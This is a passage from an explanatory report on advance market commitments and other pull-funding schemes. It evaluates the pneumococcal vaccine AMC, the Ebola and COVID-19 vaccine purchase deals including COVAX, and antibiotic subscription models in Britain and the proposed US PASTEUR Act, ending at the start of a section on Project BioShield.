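Gavi made concessions to get some of the price cuts. For Pfizer's lower price in 2013, it guaranteed the tail price on 80 per cent of the doses due between 2013 and 2015 and agreed to buy the new contract's $7 doses sooner. In effect, it took over some of the demand risk that the original terms had left with Pfizer.

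### Where the figure of 700,000 lives comes from

Kremer and colleagues write that the vaccine saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The same number appears in Gavi's annual report as a projection, made in late 2018, that use of the vaccine would avert "over 700,000 future deaths" among children in Gavi-supported countries by 2020. It was calculated from estimates of how many children had received the vaccine, a forecast of how many more would, and mathematical models of the effect of vaccination on disease, rather than from a count of lives saved.

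The scheme originally aimed to prevent seven million childhood deaths by 2030. The mid-term evaluation, Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), put deaths averted through 2015 at between 230,000 and 290,000. According to Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, it also projected that a little over three million would be averted by 2030.

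Field studies are good evidence that the vaccine works. In the Manhiça district of Mozambique, nearly 90 per cent of children got all three doses. Researchers estimated that severe disease from the strains in the vaccine fell by 94 per cent there and pneumonia confirmed by X-ray by 85 per cent, although there were few severe cases each month. In Bangladesh, fewer of the children young enough to be immunised carried the vaccine's strains, but 17 to 20 per cent more carried other strains. If those other strains cause much disease, they will offset some of the benefit.

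More recent mortality figures are consistent with this. SECURE PCV's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026) reports that pneumococcal deaths among children under five fell by about 70 per cent worldwide, from 688,000 in 2000 to 211,000 in 2023. Among people over 70, whom the AMC did not cover, pneumococcal deaths rose by 24 per cent. But the fall among children is measured from ten years before the first AMC dose, and some of it must be due to better nutrition and treatment and to vaccination outside Gavi countries.

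### What would have happened anyway

The estimate of 700,000 lives saved compares pneumococcal vaccination with none at all. The AMC cannot be credited with all of those lives, because some children in these countries would have received the vaccine without it. Gavi had decided in 2006 to offer the vaccine, before the donors made their pledge. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that "we lack a valid counterfactual", because they do not know when firms would otherwise have supplied the vaccine or at what price.

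Kremer and colleagues instead compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Gavi supported the rotavirus vaccine over a similar period but without an AMC. For each vaccine, they divide coverage in Gavi countries by worldwide coverage and follow the ratio from the year the vaccine was introduced globally, which they set at 2008 for pneumococcus and 2006 for rotavirus. Gavi countries caught up with the world almost five years faster on the pneumococcal vaccine. Shortages of rotavirus vaccine were also worse, which suggests that its makers expanded more slowly.

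To turn this into a number of children, let P be pneumococcal coverage in Gavi countries, P* its coverage worldwide, R and R* the same figures for rotavirus, and N the number of infants in Gavi countries. For each year t after introduction, the calculation is

extra children immunised = (P/P* − R/R*) × P* × N,

and the total adds up years 2 to 10. Suppose that in some year the ratio is 0.9 for pneumococcus and 0.4 for rotavirus, that world coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine is 40 per cent, and that Gavi countries have 80 million infants. The gap of 0.5, times 0.4, times 80 million, gives 16 million children. With the real figures the total is 67 million. At three doses each and 0.063 years of healthy life per dose, that is a little over 12 million years of healthy life.

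There are several reasons to treat this number with caution:

- It rests on a single comparison. Kremer and colleagues looked at six vaccines and rejected the others for reasons that make sense, such as being old products or going to older children, but one pair of vaccines cannot separate the effect of the AMC from everything else that differed between them.
- The pneumococcal count starts in 2008, although the vaccine for rich-country strains is older. An earlier start would make the catch-up look slower.
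- The ratio also rises when the rest of the world is slow. Many middle-income countries outside the scheme held back because of the price, which makes Gavi countries look quicker by comparison.
- All three economists helped to design the AMC. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of signed public reviews of their paper, lists robustness checks on the estimates as an obvious next step and notes that the paper did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

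The two later evaluations of the scheme reached similar results by similar methods. Boston Consulting Group found that access and coverage were three to four times ahead of those for the Hib and rotavirus vaccines at the same stage. But Gavi says in its summary of that work that the results cannot be attributed to the AMC alone. It lists as other likely causes an earlier programme to speed up pneumococcal vaccines, Gavi's own push to introduce new vaccines, and a strong WHO recommendation that came before the AMC.

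The final evaluation compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the Hib, rotavirus and HPV vaccines, and also drew on interviews with 71 experts. Gavi countries adopted the pneumococcal vaccine faster than any of the other three. The evaluators concluded that the AMC probably sped up adoption and saved lives, though Gavi's English summary adds that demand could well have been high without it because the disease kills so many children.

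Their interviews also cast doubt on Gavi's assumption that governments would respond to the AMC's promise of secure supply and stable prices over the long term. Few national decision-makers knew much about the AMC. They adopted the vaccine because of the disease burden, because Gavi urged them to, and because doses were available in the short term. If the AMC made a difference, it did so mainly by adding to supply and perhaps by giving Gavi a stronger reason to promote this vaccine over others.

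Even the effect on supply is uncertain. GSK and Pfizer invested about $500 million between them in extra capacity, but they had planned at least part of that before the AMC began.

Kremer and colleagues reply that even a small chance that the AMC sped up adoption would have made it worthwhile, because at the programme's initial prices each year of healthy life gained through the vaccine cost only about $83.

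By the end of 2019 the AMC had paid out $1.24 billion in top-ups. The 67 million extra children would have needed 201 million doses. At $3.50 a dose plus $1 for delivery, those would have cost about another $900 million. If the AMC caused the whole gap, a year of healthy life cost about $180. If it caused a quarter of the gap, the cost was about $490, and if it caused a tenth, about $1,100.

All three figures are below $1,638, the average income per head in Gavi countries and WHO's standard for a highly cost-effective programme. They are also above $150, so a donor with an opportunity at that price would have done better to take it. The calculation somewhat understates the AMC's cost-effectiveness, because it leaves out children immunised after 2018 and treats the top-up entirely as an extra cost, although the firms might have charged Gavi more without it.

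### Did the donors pay too much?

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) objected that the pneumococcal contracts cost too much, as Donald Light had earlier said of AMCs in general. MSF (2020) argued that the designers had too little information about the firms' costs, and too few people with experience of economics or the vaccine industry, to negotiate the price well. With better information, a ceiling below $3.50 might have been enough. MSF also worried that countries would struggle to pay even the tail price once they lost Gavi's support.

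Kremer and colleagues answer that the price should not be judged against the cost of making a dose, because a firm also has to recover the cost of its factory and may fear that a low price in poor countries will lead richer ones to demand the same. They point out that lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose, and the US government $137. Gavi got a large discount on those prices, but the firms might still have supplied the vaccine for less than $3.50.

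The economists concede to their critics that Gavi may have overpaid. Both firms stayed in after cutting their prices, even though one probably had much higher costs than the other, which suggests that at least one would have joined for less. If Gavi had paid $2.90 a dose from the beginning, it would have saved roughly $300 million on the doses UNICEF bought up to 2016. But $2.90 is the price for Pfizer's four-dose vial, which WHO approved only in 2016. Earlier doses may well have cost more to make, so any overpayment could be much smaller.

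Critics also objected to who received the money. In a June statement, MSF (2020) noted that Pfizer and GSK already had vaccines close to market when the AMC began. In a press release, MSF said the two firms had received $1.2 billion from the fund, and that they charged Gavi about $9 to immunise a child but received $21 with the top-up. The $21 figure applies only to the roughly one-fifth of doses that carried a top-up. Averaged over a whole contract, the top-up adds $2.25 a child.

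The defence is that the donors were paying for capacity and low long-term prices, which firms could still withhold even with finished vaccines. This is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. The top-ups were more than twice what the two firms invested in capacity, and nobody knows how much of that investment the AMC caused. The ratio does not prove that the firms received a windfall, however, because the top-ups were also part of the price of the doses.

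Middle-income countries outside the scheme fared worse. MSF reported that Pfizer and GSK had charged some of them as much as $80 a child, and that many had not started using the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues agree that opening the AMC to more countries could have saved more lives, but they suspect the firms would then have wanted a higher price, because the scheme would have cut into their more profitable sales.

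The donors had also hoped to attract a manufacturer from a developing country, whose competition would bring prices down, but for nearly ten years none came. MSF's *US$262 million subsidy should not go to pharma giants Pfizer and GSK* (2019) urged Gavi's board to stop paying the two firms from what was left of the fund. Six months later Gavi awarded $75 million to Serum Institute of India. The new price was $2 a dose, 43 per cent below the $3.50 at which the AMC started, according to the announcement reproduced in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020).

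Serum's vaccine reached the market five years later than the planners had expected. The final evaluators found no sign that firms developed new vaccines faster after 2010 than before, and the manufacturers they interviewed did not credit the AMC with speeding their research. The 73 countries make up only about a tenth of the world market by value, so the scheme was a small factor in any firm's decisions. Kremer and colleagues think reserving money for later suppliers may have helped attract Serum, but they note that its vaccine also received substantial push funding.

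Holding the money back had a drawback. In each of its first four tenders, UNICEF ordered less than the forecast demand, partly to leave room for new firms, and in the early years this coincided with shortages. The evaluators blamed Gavi for never making clear whether it cared more about expanding supply quickly or encouraging new products. They thought a scheme that put supply first might have reached children sooner, and that a differently structured one might have sped up research.

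Serum's contract runs for ten years but covers only 10 million doses a year, a twentieth of the original target. In its report on 2019, Gavi had worried that new manufacturers could offer their lowest prices only once they sold large volumes, but that countries would be slow to switch vaccines until they saw those prices.

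## Ebola and COVID-19 vaccines bought before approval

Pneumococcus kills at a fairly steady rate, so Gavi could plan its purchases over ten years. Epidemics are harder to plan for because nobody knows beforehand whether there will be any demand for a vaccine, and once one starts, every month of delay does harm. The buyers of Ebola and COVID-19 vaccines mostly used advance purchase agreements, which are contracts with a named supplier for a product not yet approved or made, often with part of the money paid up front. These agreements require the buyer to choose its suppliers, whereas an AMC is open to any firm that meets the standard.

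### Ebola

The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 killed more than 11,300 people. Work on vaccines had started over a decade before, mainly out of fear of bioterrorism, but no manufacturer had a vaccine in late-stage trials when the outbreak began. Earlier outbreaks had been small and had mostly struck poor rural areas, so there was hardly any market. In 2014 Gavi pledged $300 million to buy an Ebola vaccine, according to Medical Xpress' *Global Vaccine promises $5 million to develop Ebola vaccine* (2016). Late in 2014 Merck bought the rights to a candidate that Canadian government scientists had engineered.

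By January 2016 the epidemic was almost over, and interest in the vaccine might end with it. Gavi then signed an advance purchase commitment with Merck. Under the terms described in Gavi's *Agreement will help push vaccine towards regulatory approval* (2016), Gavi paid $5 million towards development, on the understanding that Merck would apply for a licence by the end of 2017. Merck also had to keep 300,000 doses of the unlicensed vaccine ready from May 2016, for use in trials or an emergency. If regulators approved the vaccine, Gavi could start buying it for a stockpile. Scientific American's *Unusual Deal Ensures Ebola Vaccine Supply* reports that Gavi had never before committed to buy an unlicensed vaccine.

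The $5 million was push funding, and too small to explain why Merck developed the vaccine. It comes to about $17 for each dose held ready, and other funders, including the Wellcome Trust, had already helped pay for trials. The prospect of sales to the stockpile was a larger inducement. Gavi's chief executive, Seth Berkley, told Reuters that companies needed confidence that "there is somebody to buy it". But the deal is weak evidence that a purchase promise can start research, because an interim analysis of a trial in Guinea had already suggested that the vaccine worked.

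The requirement to keep 300,000 doses available turned out to matter more than the deadline. Merck missed the 2017 date, and European and American regulators approved the vaccine only in late 2019. Ebola outbreaks had begun in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, and health workers there used the unlicensed vaccine under research rules. They had vaccinated more than 300,000 people by the time the largest outbreak ended in 2020. Merck might have supplied doses without the agreement, but the agreement obliged it to have them on hand when nobody knew whether there would be another outbreak. In January 2021 Gavi (2021) announced a stockpile of 500,000 licensed doses, free to the poorer countries it supports.

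### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its defence and health departments to get COVID-19 vaccines made quickly. It backed six candidates. GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog, values the awards made between March and November 2020 at $12.8 billion, for development and an initial 600 million doses. The terms differed considerably between firms, partly because some had more mature products and more factories than others.

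| | Pfizer | Moderna | Janssen |
|---|---|---|---|
| US money for development | None | $430 million, awarded in April 2020 | A separate award in early 2020 |
| First order of 100 million doses | $1.95 billion | About $1.2 billion | $1 billion |
| When the government pays for the order | After authorisation, as doses arrive | At production milestones, with or without authorisation | At production milestones, with or without authorisation |
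| If the firm abandons the vaccine or fails to get it authorised | The government can withdraw and expects to pay nothing | The government can cancel, but has paid for the milestones already met | The government pays for finished doses and part of the price of unfinished ones |

Pfizer's US contract was pull funding, though its partner BioNTech also received development money from the German government. Moderna's funding was mostly push. The $430 million paid for trials and for scaling up production, and the milestone payments rewarded the firm for making doses that might prove useless. The clearest pull element was a bonus of $3 a dose if regulators authorised the vaccine by 31 January 2021, which they did on 18 December 2020.

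The two approaches cost about the same when the vaccines worked. Moderna's basic price was $12.25 a dose. With the bonus and the $430 million in development money, the first 100 million doses cost $19.55 each, against $19.50 for Pfizer's. The comparison is rough because some of the development money also helped Moderna make later doses, and any further development awards would raise Moderna's figure. But it gives some idea of what Pfizer may have charged for carrying the risk itself. Had both vaccines failed, the government would have lost hundreds of millions of dollars on Moderna and little or nothing on Pfizer.

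Pfizer's vaccine was also the first to be authorised, a week before Moderna's, so public money for factories was not always essential to speed. Someone still had to pay for production before the trial results came in. Pfizer could do that from its own funds once it had a large order. Moderna had never sold a product, and officials told GAO that interim payments helped its cash flow. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* calls this kind of spending "at-risk" because the government was paying to make vaccines that might prove unsafe or ineffective.

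By late March 2021, regulators had authorised three of the six vaccines. The first production orders for all six came to $8.75 billion, of which $4.6 billion was for the three still without authorisation, from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi. The government could cancel those orders without paying the full sum, but it would owe something for work already done. A buyer who wants several vaccines in production before knowing which will succeed has to accept such costs.

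Paying for development also helped the government monitor production. The five other companies let officials into their factories to watch for problems, but Pfizer, which had taken no development money, did not give the government the same view. That mattered when deliveries ran late at the end of 2020. Moncef Slaoui, who had led the programme's scientific work, later said he wished Pfizer had been more open, though he attributed the delays to the ordinary difficulties of making vaccines. The public had also expected more doses than the contracts required, which was only 55 million from Pfizer and Moderna by the end of the year, according to WGCU News (2021).

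### What an earlier vaccine was worth

By mid-March 2021 the government had committed at least $20 billion to the programme, and the total later passed $30 billion, as Rappler reported. Whether that was a lot depends on the value of faster supply, which *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) estimates. The paper defines a unit of capacity as the investment needed to supply one full course of vaccine a year, including the transport and staff to deliver and administer it.

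Their central assumption is that the pandemic does $1 trillion of harm a month. The International Monetary Fund had estimated lost output at $12 trillion over two years, or $500 billion a month, and the economists double this to allow for damage to health and education. They consider the figure cautious because one estimate for the United States put total harm at more than five times the loss of GDP. They also assume that half the capacity starts production in January 2021 and half in April, that rich countries receive the doses they have contracted for, and that the world uses every course until 70 per cent of people are vaccinated.

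The third column below, worked out from their totals, gives the value of each additional billion courses of capacity, divided by a billion.

| Yearly capacity, billion courses | Total benefit, $ trillion | Value per course of the last billion | Months to vaccinate 70% of people in rich countries | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | $10,500 | 31.5 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | $4,500 | 16.5 | 33.7 |
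| 3 | 17.4 | $2,400 | 11.5 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 18.8 | $1,400 | 9.0 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 19.7 | $900 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

The often-quoted value of $5,800 per course is the average for the first three billion courses. A government deciding whether to pay for another factory should look at the value of the next course, which is much lower. That value also depends on how soon the factory opens. Castillo and colleagues calculate that adding a billion courses to a base of three billion would be worth $989 billion if the new capacity started in April 2021 but $576 billion if it started in July, a loss of $413 billion from a three-month delay.

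Suppose factories for that extra billion courses cost $10 billion, a made-up figure, and the vaccine has a one-in-five chance of working. Waiting for the trial results avoids an expected waste of $8 billion, because four times in five the factories would be useless. But if waiting delays production from April to July, it gives up an expected benefit of about $83 billion, a fifth of $413 billion, so the government should build at once. A firm with a fixed order for a billion courses would collect the same revenue if it waited, only three months later, so it has little reason to risk $10 billion of its own money.

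This is why Castillo and colleagues want governments to contract for capacity as well as doses, as the pneumococcal scheme did with its supply commitments. Delivery deadlines help only if firms are penalized for missing them, and no firm is likely to accept penalties as large as the harm a late vaccine does to society. Paying up front may even be cheaper for the government, because it leaves firms less room to profit from their private knowledge of their costs and chances of success.

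The estimates probably overstate the value of adding capacity in 2021. The world had administered 11.2 billion doses by the end of March 2022, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025). At two doses a course, that is a pace of about 4.5 billion courses a year, well above the three billion in the central case. With a base of four billion, the model values an extra billion courses at between $257 billion and $540 billion. The assumption that people would use every course also proved wrong in 2022, when demand fell below supply. But even $257 a course is several times the $6 to $40 that buyers were paying, so the argument for building more capacity sooner holds even if the true value was much lower than estimated.

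It is harder to say how much of the actual capacity the advance contracts produced. Alex Tabarrok, one of the economists behind the estimates, writes in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021) that if advance commitments raised capacity from two billion courses to three billion, they were worth $2.4 trillion. That figure is the difference between two rows of the table. Nobody has shown that the commitments raised capacity by that much, and Tabarrok had himself urged governments to buy in advance.

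### COVAX and its "advance market commitment"

COVAX was an attempt to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world. Gavi, WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, set it up in April 2020. Eventually 193 countries and territories took part. The richer ones were to pay for their own doses, while donors paid for doses for 92 poorer ones through a fund called the COVAX Advance Market Commitment.

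The fund had little in common with the pneumococcal AMC apart from the name. Gavi pooled money from donors and negotiated a separate purchase agreement with each manufacturer, rather than making a standing offer of a fixed subsidy to any firm that met a specification. There was also no tail price. More than half the doses Gavi secured were options, which it could decline to buy. It used options because it did not yet have the donors' cash and could not tell how many doses countries would want. This made sense for a buyer in that position, but the options bound only the manufacturers, whereas an AMC is supposed to work by binding the buyer.

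One deal did pay for production ahead of time, when Gavi and the Gates Foundation put money into expanding the Serum Institute of India, which became the most important supplier for poorer countries. COVAX sent its first doses to India in January 2021 and to Ghana on 24 February. Six weeks after the Ghana delivery, it had shipped 38 million doses to 100 countries. This was much faster than usual, as poor countries typically wait years for a new vaccine.

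India then halted vaccine exports as its own epidemic worsened. Cooper, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study*, found that deliveries to the poorer countries were small and irregular for the first half of 2021 and picked up strongly only in the last quarter. By the end of the year COVAX had distributed just under a billion doses, against a target of two billion. The countries covered by the donor fund had received 833 million, against a target of 950 million. Most of those 833 million doses came late in the year, after many months in which these countries had few doses even for their health workers.

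The money spent on Serum's factory did produce vaccine, which the Indian government bought directly during the export halt. Cooper and colleagues think India vaccinated more of its people than it otherwise could have. COVAX had helped pay for the capacity but did not control its output. A contract with a manufacturer is of little use when the manufacturer's government blocks exports, and COVAX had no second supplier large enough to fill the gap.

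The other obstacle was the orders that rich countries had already placed. COVAX's designers expected those countries to make some deals of their own, but not on such a scale. Castillo and colleagues projected from the contracts signed by early 2021 that the world would take twice as long as rich countries to vaccinate 70 per cent of its people. A contract for doses mainly buys a place in the queue, so a buyer who moves up delays someone else. COVAX also paid some of the lowest prices in the market, which let it buy more doses with its funds but gave manufacturers a reason to supply others first. Cooper and colleagues recommend that a future buyer consider how price affects access when competing with rich countries.

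COVAX could not raise cash quickly in 2020 because many donors needed months to approve their contributions. A review of COVAX's parent programme found that it had raised $23.5 billion, about two-thirds of it for COVAX, but too slowly. People surveyed for that review favoured a standing facility with access to credit, according to Health Policy Watch's *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was ‘Too Ambitious’*. Cooper and colleagues also call for more money that can be put at risk at the start of an outbreak, but they could not establish that the shortage of cash did much to delay COVAX's deals, or that earlier deals would have brought earlier deliveries. India had stopped exports and rich governments were outbidding everyone, so having cash sooner might have improved COVAX's position without putting it at the front of the queue.

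The poorest countries still relied heavily on COVAX, which supplied 79 per cent of the vaccine that low-income countries in the scheme received in 2021, compared with 38 per cent in lower-middle-income countries other than India. By the end of 2023 it had shipped 1.98 billion doses. Only 53 per cent came from its own purchase agreements, and the rest were donations, many of them from countries that had bought more than they needed. Donations helped COVAX obtain sought-after mRNA vaccines, such as Pfizer's, but they also made poor countries' supply depend on when donors released doses, which sometimes arrived close to expiry.

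By 2022, supply was no longer the main constraint. Many countries lacked cold storage and staff, and people had become less willing to be vaccinated. In June 2021 Gavi approved $775 million to help countries deliver the doses, but little of it had reached them by the end of that year. Across the 92 countries, the share of people who had completed a first course rose from 28 to 52 per cent between January and November 2022. Castillo and colleagues count staff and transport as part of capacity in their estimates, and COVAX had paid for both late.

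With too much vaccine on the way, COVAX declined many of its options and renegotiated its firm orders from 2.2 billion doses down to 1.4 billion. RTI International reports that this reduced waste, since manufacturers had not yet made some of the doses. Several people interviewed for the evaluation wondered whether firms would trust a similar buyer next time. If firms doubt a buyer's promise, future advance commitments will have to be larger to persuade them.

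Both evaluations conclude that COVAX made a large difference in low-income countries but fell short of its aim of equal access worldwide. They are not fully independent of each other. Gavi commissioned the first, and Gavi and its COVAX partners commissioned the second. The consultancy Itad wrote the first and contributed staff to the second, including the first report's lead author. Neither evaluation could establish how many doses these countries would have obtained without COVAX. Some would have made their own deals, as many tried to do in 2021, though the poorest would probably have waited even longer.

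### Factories in Africa

The shortages of 2021 made African governments keener to have their own manufacturers. In 2024 Gavi launched the African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator, through which it plans to provide more than $1 billion over ten years to firms making vaccines on the continent. Under this pull scheme, a manufacturer earns a payment when WHO certifies its vaccine, and a top-up on doses it sells through Gavi's tenders.

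By 2026 the accelerator is only two years into its planned decade. A new plant can take longer than that to build and certify, so it is too early to judge the scheme by the doses it has paid for. It resembles Pfizer's contract more than Moderna's, because a firm must finance its factory before it is paid. Established manufacturers may manage this, but newcomers are likely to also need grants or lenders willing to wait for repayment. African factories would make the continent less exposed to an Indian export ban, though most African countries would still have to import vaccines from another one.

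## Antibiotics and biodefence products that may never be used

Some safeguards provide most of their benefit while unused. Doctors reserve a new antibiotic for infections that older drugs can't treat, because bacteria develop resistance faster the more people take it. A government that stockpiles anthrax vaccine hopes never to use it. An AMC pays its top-up only when somebody takes the product, so it would pay least for these products when things go well.

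### Paying for a drug to be available

A health service can instead pay a fixed annual fee to have a drug available, regardless of how many patients take it. This subscription is also called a "delinked" payment because it cuts the link between a firm's revenue and its sales.

Suppose a firm must spend £6 million a year to keep an antibiotic on the market, plus £200 for each course of treatment it makes. The table uses invented numbers to compare the firm's yearly profit under two ways of paying it.

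| Courses used in the year | Profit at £2,000 a course | Profit with a fixed fee of £10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −£6.0 million | £4.0 million |
| 1,500 | −£3.3 million | £3.7 million |
| 5,000 | £3.0 million | £3.0 million |
| 10,000 | £12.0 million | £2.0 million |

When the health service pays for each course, the firm must sell about 3,300 courses a year to break even. If only 1,500 patients need the drug, the firm has to persuade doctors to give it to another 1,800 who would have done as well on an older one. A higher price helps only if the firm can forecast demand. At £4,200 a course, it breaks even with 1,500 patients a year but loses £2 million if there are only 1,000.

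With the fixed fee, each extra course costs the firm £200 and earns it nothing. This removes the incentive to oversell, but it also leaves the firm with no financial reason to meet a surge in demand, when patients most need the drug. A subscription contract therefore has to oblige the firm to supply what doctors ask for.

The fee also changes the timing of a firm's income. Woods points out in *Antimicrobial drug pricing* that doctors may not need large quantities of a valuable antibiotic until resistant infections become more common. A firm paid by volume may earn too little in the early years to justify the research.

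### Approved drugs and bankrupt companies

Achaogen, a biotechnology company, brought a new antibiotic for serious drug-resistant infections to market and then filed for bankruptcy. So did another company, Melinta. Fortier and Gold, in *Beating Antibiotic Resistance Takes New Policies, Not Just New Drugs*, blame a business model that depends on sales volume, which conflicts with the way doctors have to use these drugs. CIDRAP News' *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development* reports that several small firms have gone bankrupt even after winning approval, and that many large ones have left the field.

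Research grants would not have solved this problem, because they help a firm reach approval and the losses in the table begin afterwards. But a bankruptcy doesn't prove that a drug deserved rescue, since a firm can also fail because doctors see little advantage in its product. Low sales don't show whether doctors are keeping a drug in reserve or don't want it, so a payer that ignores sales needs some other way to tell.

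### The British subscription

In July 2022, the National Health Service (NHS) began paying by subscription for the antibiotics cefiderocol (made by Shionogi) and ceftazidime–avibactam (sold by Pfizer). NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* describes the NHS as the first health system to test such a scheme. *Designing eligibility and evaluation criteria for antibacterial pull incentives* (Anderson, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) puts the fee at up to £10 million a year for each drug. Shionogi's contract ran for three years, with an option to extend it by up to seven more.

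The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on whether treatments are worth their cost, assessed the two drugs. A standard assessment counts the extra healthy life that a medicine gives the patients who take it. But an antibiotic can also stop an infection from spreading, and surgery and chemotherapy are safer when doctors can treat infections. NICE tried to include these wider benefits.

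*Missing Pieces of the Puzzle to Address Market Failures for Antibiotics* explains that NICE's committee estimated each drug's value to the NHS over 20 years, then assigned at least 60 per cent of it to the first ten, when the drug is typically still under patent. For a drug worth £150 million over 20 years, 60 per cent would be £90 million, which would support a fee of £9 million a year for the first ten years. The fee would be £7.5 million a year if the committee had spread the value evenly.

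Woods, who worked on the assessments of both drugs, notes that some commentators would rather set the fee high enough to cover the cost of research than base it on the drug's value. That might do more to keep developers in business, but it could also mean paying a high fee for a drug that was expensive to develop and does little good.

In August 2024 NHS England invited bids for a larger scheme covering all four nations of the UK. Its budget is £100m a year, according to the Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m a year*. A panel convened by NICE now scores each drug on 17 criteria, and the score determines the fee. The most heavily weighted criteria are how well the drug works compared with existing treatments and whether it meets a need that they don't.

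| Share of the maximum score | Annual fee in England |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent or more | £20 million |
| 70 to 79 per cent | £15 million |
| 60 to 69 per cent | £10 million |
| 50 to 59 per cent | £5 million |
| Below 50 per cent | No subscription |

Scoring drugs with points is cruder than estimating the healthy life gained. A drug that scores 80 per cent earns four times as much as one that scores 55, though the scoring does not imply that it does four times as much good. At the boundaries between payment bands, one percentage point changes the payment by £5 million a year.

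The contract deals with both incentive problems in the earlier example. Companies must guarantee supply and must not reward their sales staff for selling more of the antibiotic.

The expansion has been slow. In its guidance, NHS England expected a procurement to take six to eight months, and the tender gave April 2026 as the planned start date for contracts. In June 2026 a health minister told Parliament that the awards would probably come in November, more than two years after the invitation, with contracts starting in the first quarter of 2027 (Hodgson, 2026, *Antimicrobials*). For a small company with an approved drug, such a delay could matter as much as the size of the fee.

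There is little evidence so far that the subscription has led to new research. Companies had already developed both pilot drugs, and ceftazidime–avibactam was already on sale, so the pilot could test the payment method but not whether it leads companies to develop new antibiotics. The contracts do oblige the companies to keep supplying the NHS, though both might have done so anyway. Anderson and colleagues reviewed 28 similar incentives around the world, but they compared eligibility rules, not results.

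Britain is also too small a market to change a global company's research plans by itself. The top fee totals £200 million over ten years, a small fraction of the $3 billion that the Center for Global Development's working group proposed for a malaria vaccine. Anderson and colleagues want countries to agree on core criteria so that a developer can aim at several schemes at once.

Sweden, the other pioneer, pays for each use of a drug but guarantees the maker a minimum income. According to *Overcoming challenges in the economic evaluation of interventions to optimise antibiotic use*, its pilot also offered a bonus for unexpectedly large sales. The guarantee protects the firm when sales are low, but the firm still earns more by selling more once its income passes the minimum.

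### The PASTEUR Act

The United States is large enough for a subscription there to make a difference to research. The Pioneering Antimicrobial Subscriptions To End Upsurging Resistance (PASTEUR) Act would create one. Members of Congress first introduced a version in 2020, but neither chamber had held a floor vote on it by February 2026, when a new version appeared in the House of Representatives. Five senators introduced a companion bill on 23 June 2026. Both bills went to committee, and neither appears to have moved since.

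The U.S. Senate's *PASTEUR Act of 2026* (2026) would let the health department pay between $75 million and $300 million a year, adjusted for inflation, for a new antibiotic or antifungal drug. The contract would last ten years or until a generic copy reached the market, whichever came first. Each year the department would subtract the firm's American sales of the drug over the previous twelve months. If a contract were worth $200 million a year and the firm had sold $30 million of the drug, the government would pay $170 million. The firm would gain nothing from extra sales unless its annual American sales exceeded the contract's annual value.

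The bill provides $6 billion, which the department can spend without the usual time limit on American budgets. The department could use up to 6.5 per cent of the total to monitor resistance and encourage careful use of antibiotics, leaving about $5.6 billion. Ignoring inflation and any deduction for sales, that would pay for seven contracts at the minimum rate, while a single contract at the top rate would take $3 billion.

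The bill would do more for companies with a drug nearly ready than for those just starting research. A firm can apply only once it has an approved drug, and even then the department "may" sign a contract but does not have to. A company founded in 2027 could not be sure that any of the money would be left a decade later.

### Does a fixed fee reward useless drugs?

With a subscription, sales no longer test whether a drug is useful, so a company could collect a fee for years for a drug that doctors rarely use because it is no better than the alternatives. Some members of Congress worried about this with PASTEUR. Amanda Jezek of the Infectious Diseases Society of America, which helped redraft the bill, told CIDRAP News that people had doubted that it would produce really good drugs and feared that the health department would have too much discretion.

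The sponsors' answer is a points system similar to the British one. A drug would need a minimum score to get any contract, and a higher score would earn a larger payment. The bill would award points for features such as better results in patients with multidrug-resistant infections and a new way of attacking bacteria, but it leaves the weights and the minimum score to regulations the department has not yet written.

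Tying the fee to assessed value answers much of the objection if the threshold is high enough. The British threshold may be too low. NHS England says that its bottom band is for products of "relatively low clinical value" that are still worth something because the contract controls their use. Paying £5 million a year for such a drug is hard to justify as a reward for innovation, but it could make sense if the drug would otherwise be heavily overused.

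An assessment can also be wrong, or go out of date as resistance spreads and better drugs arrive. The NHS can move a drug to a different band, end a contract whose drug is no longer worth the fee, or decline to extend it after the first three years. These powers protect taxpayers, but they bring back some of the hold-up problem. PASTEUR would protect companies better. Its contracts would continue even if the government removed the pathogen from its list of threats, and the department could stop paying only if the company failed in specific ways, such as by withdrawing the drug from the market or breaking the contract's terms. As a result, the government might go on paying for a drug that had lost most of its value.

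### Project BioShield

Biodefence has an even weaker private market than antibiotics, since in most years nobody falls ill from an attack. After someone mailed anthrax spores in the United States in 2001, Congress passed the Project BioShield Act of 2004, which let the health department buy vaccines and treatments against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks for a national stockpile. The programme had $5.6 billion to spend over ten years. It paid suppliers for delivering doses to the stockpile, whether or not an attack ever came.

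The first and largest contract went to VaxGen, a small California company, in 2004. The Pink Sheet's *Anthrax Vaccine Is HHS' First Contract Award Under Project BioShield* reports that VaxGen would receive $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, or $11.70 a dose, and had to deliver them within three years. The deal depended on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearing the vaccine for use in an emergency.

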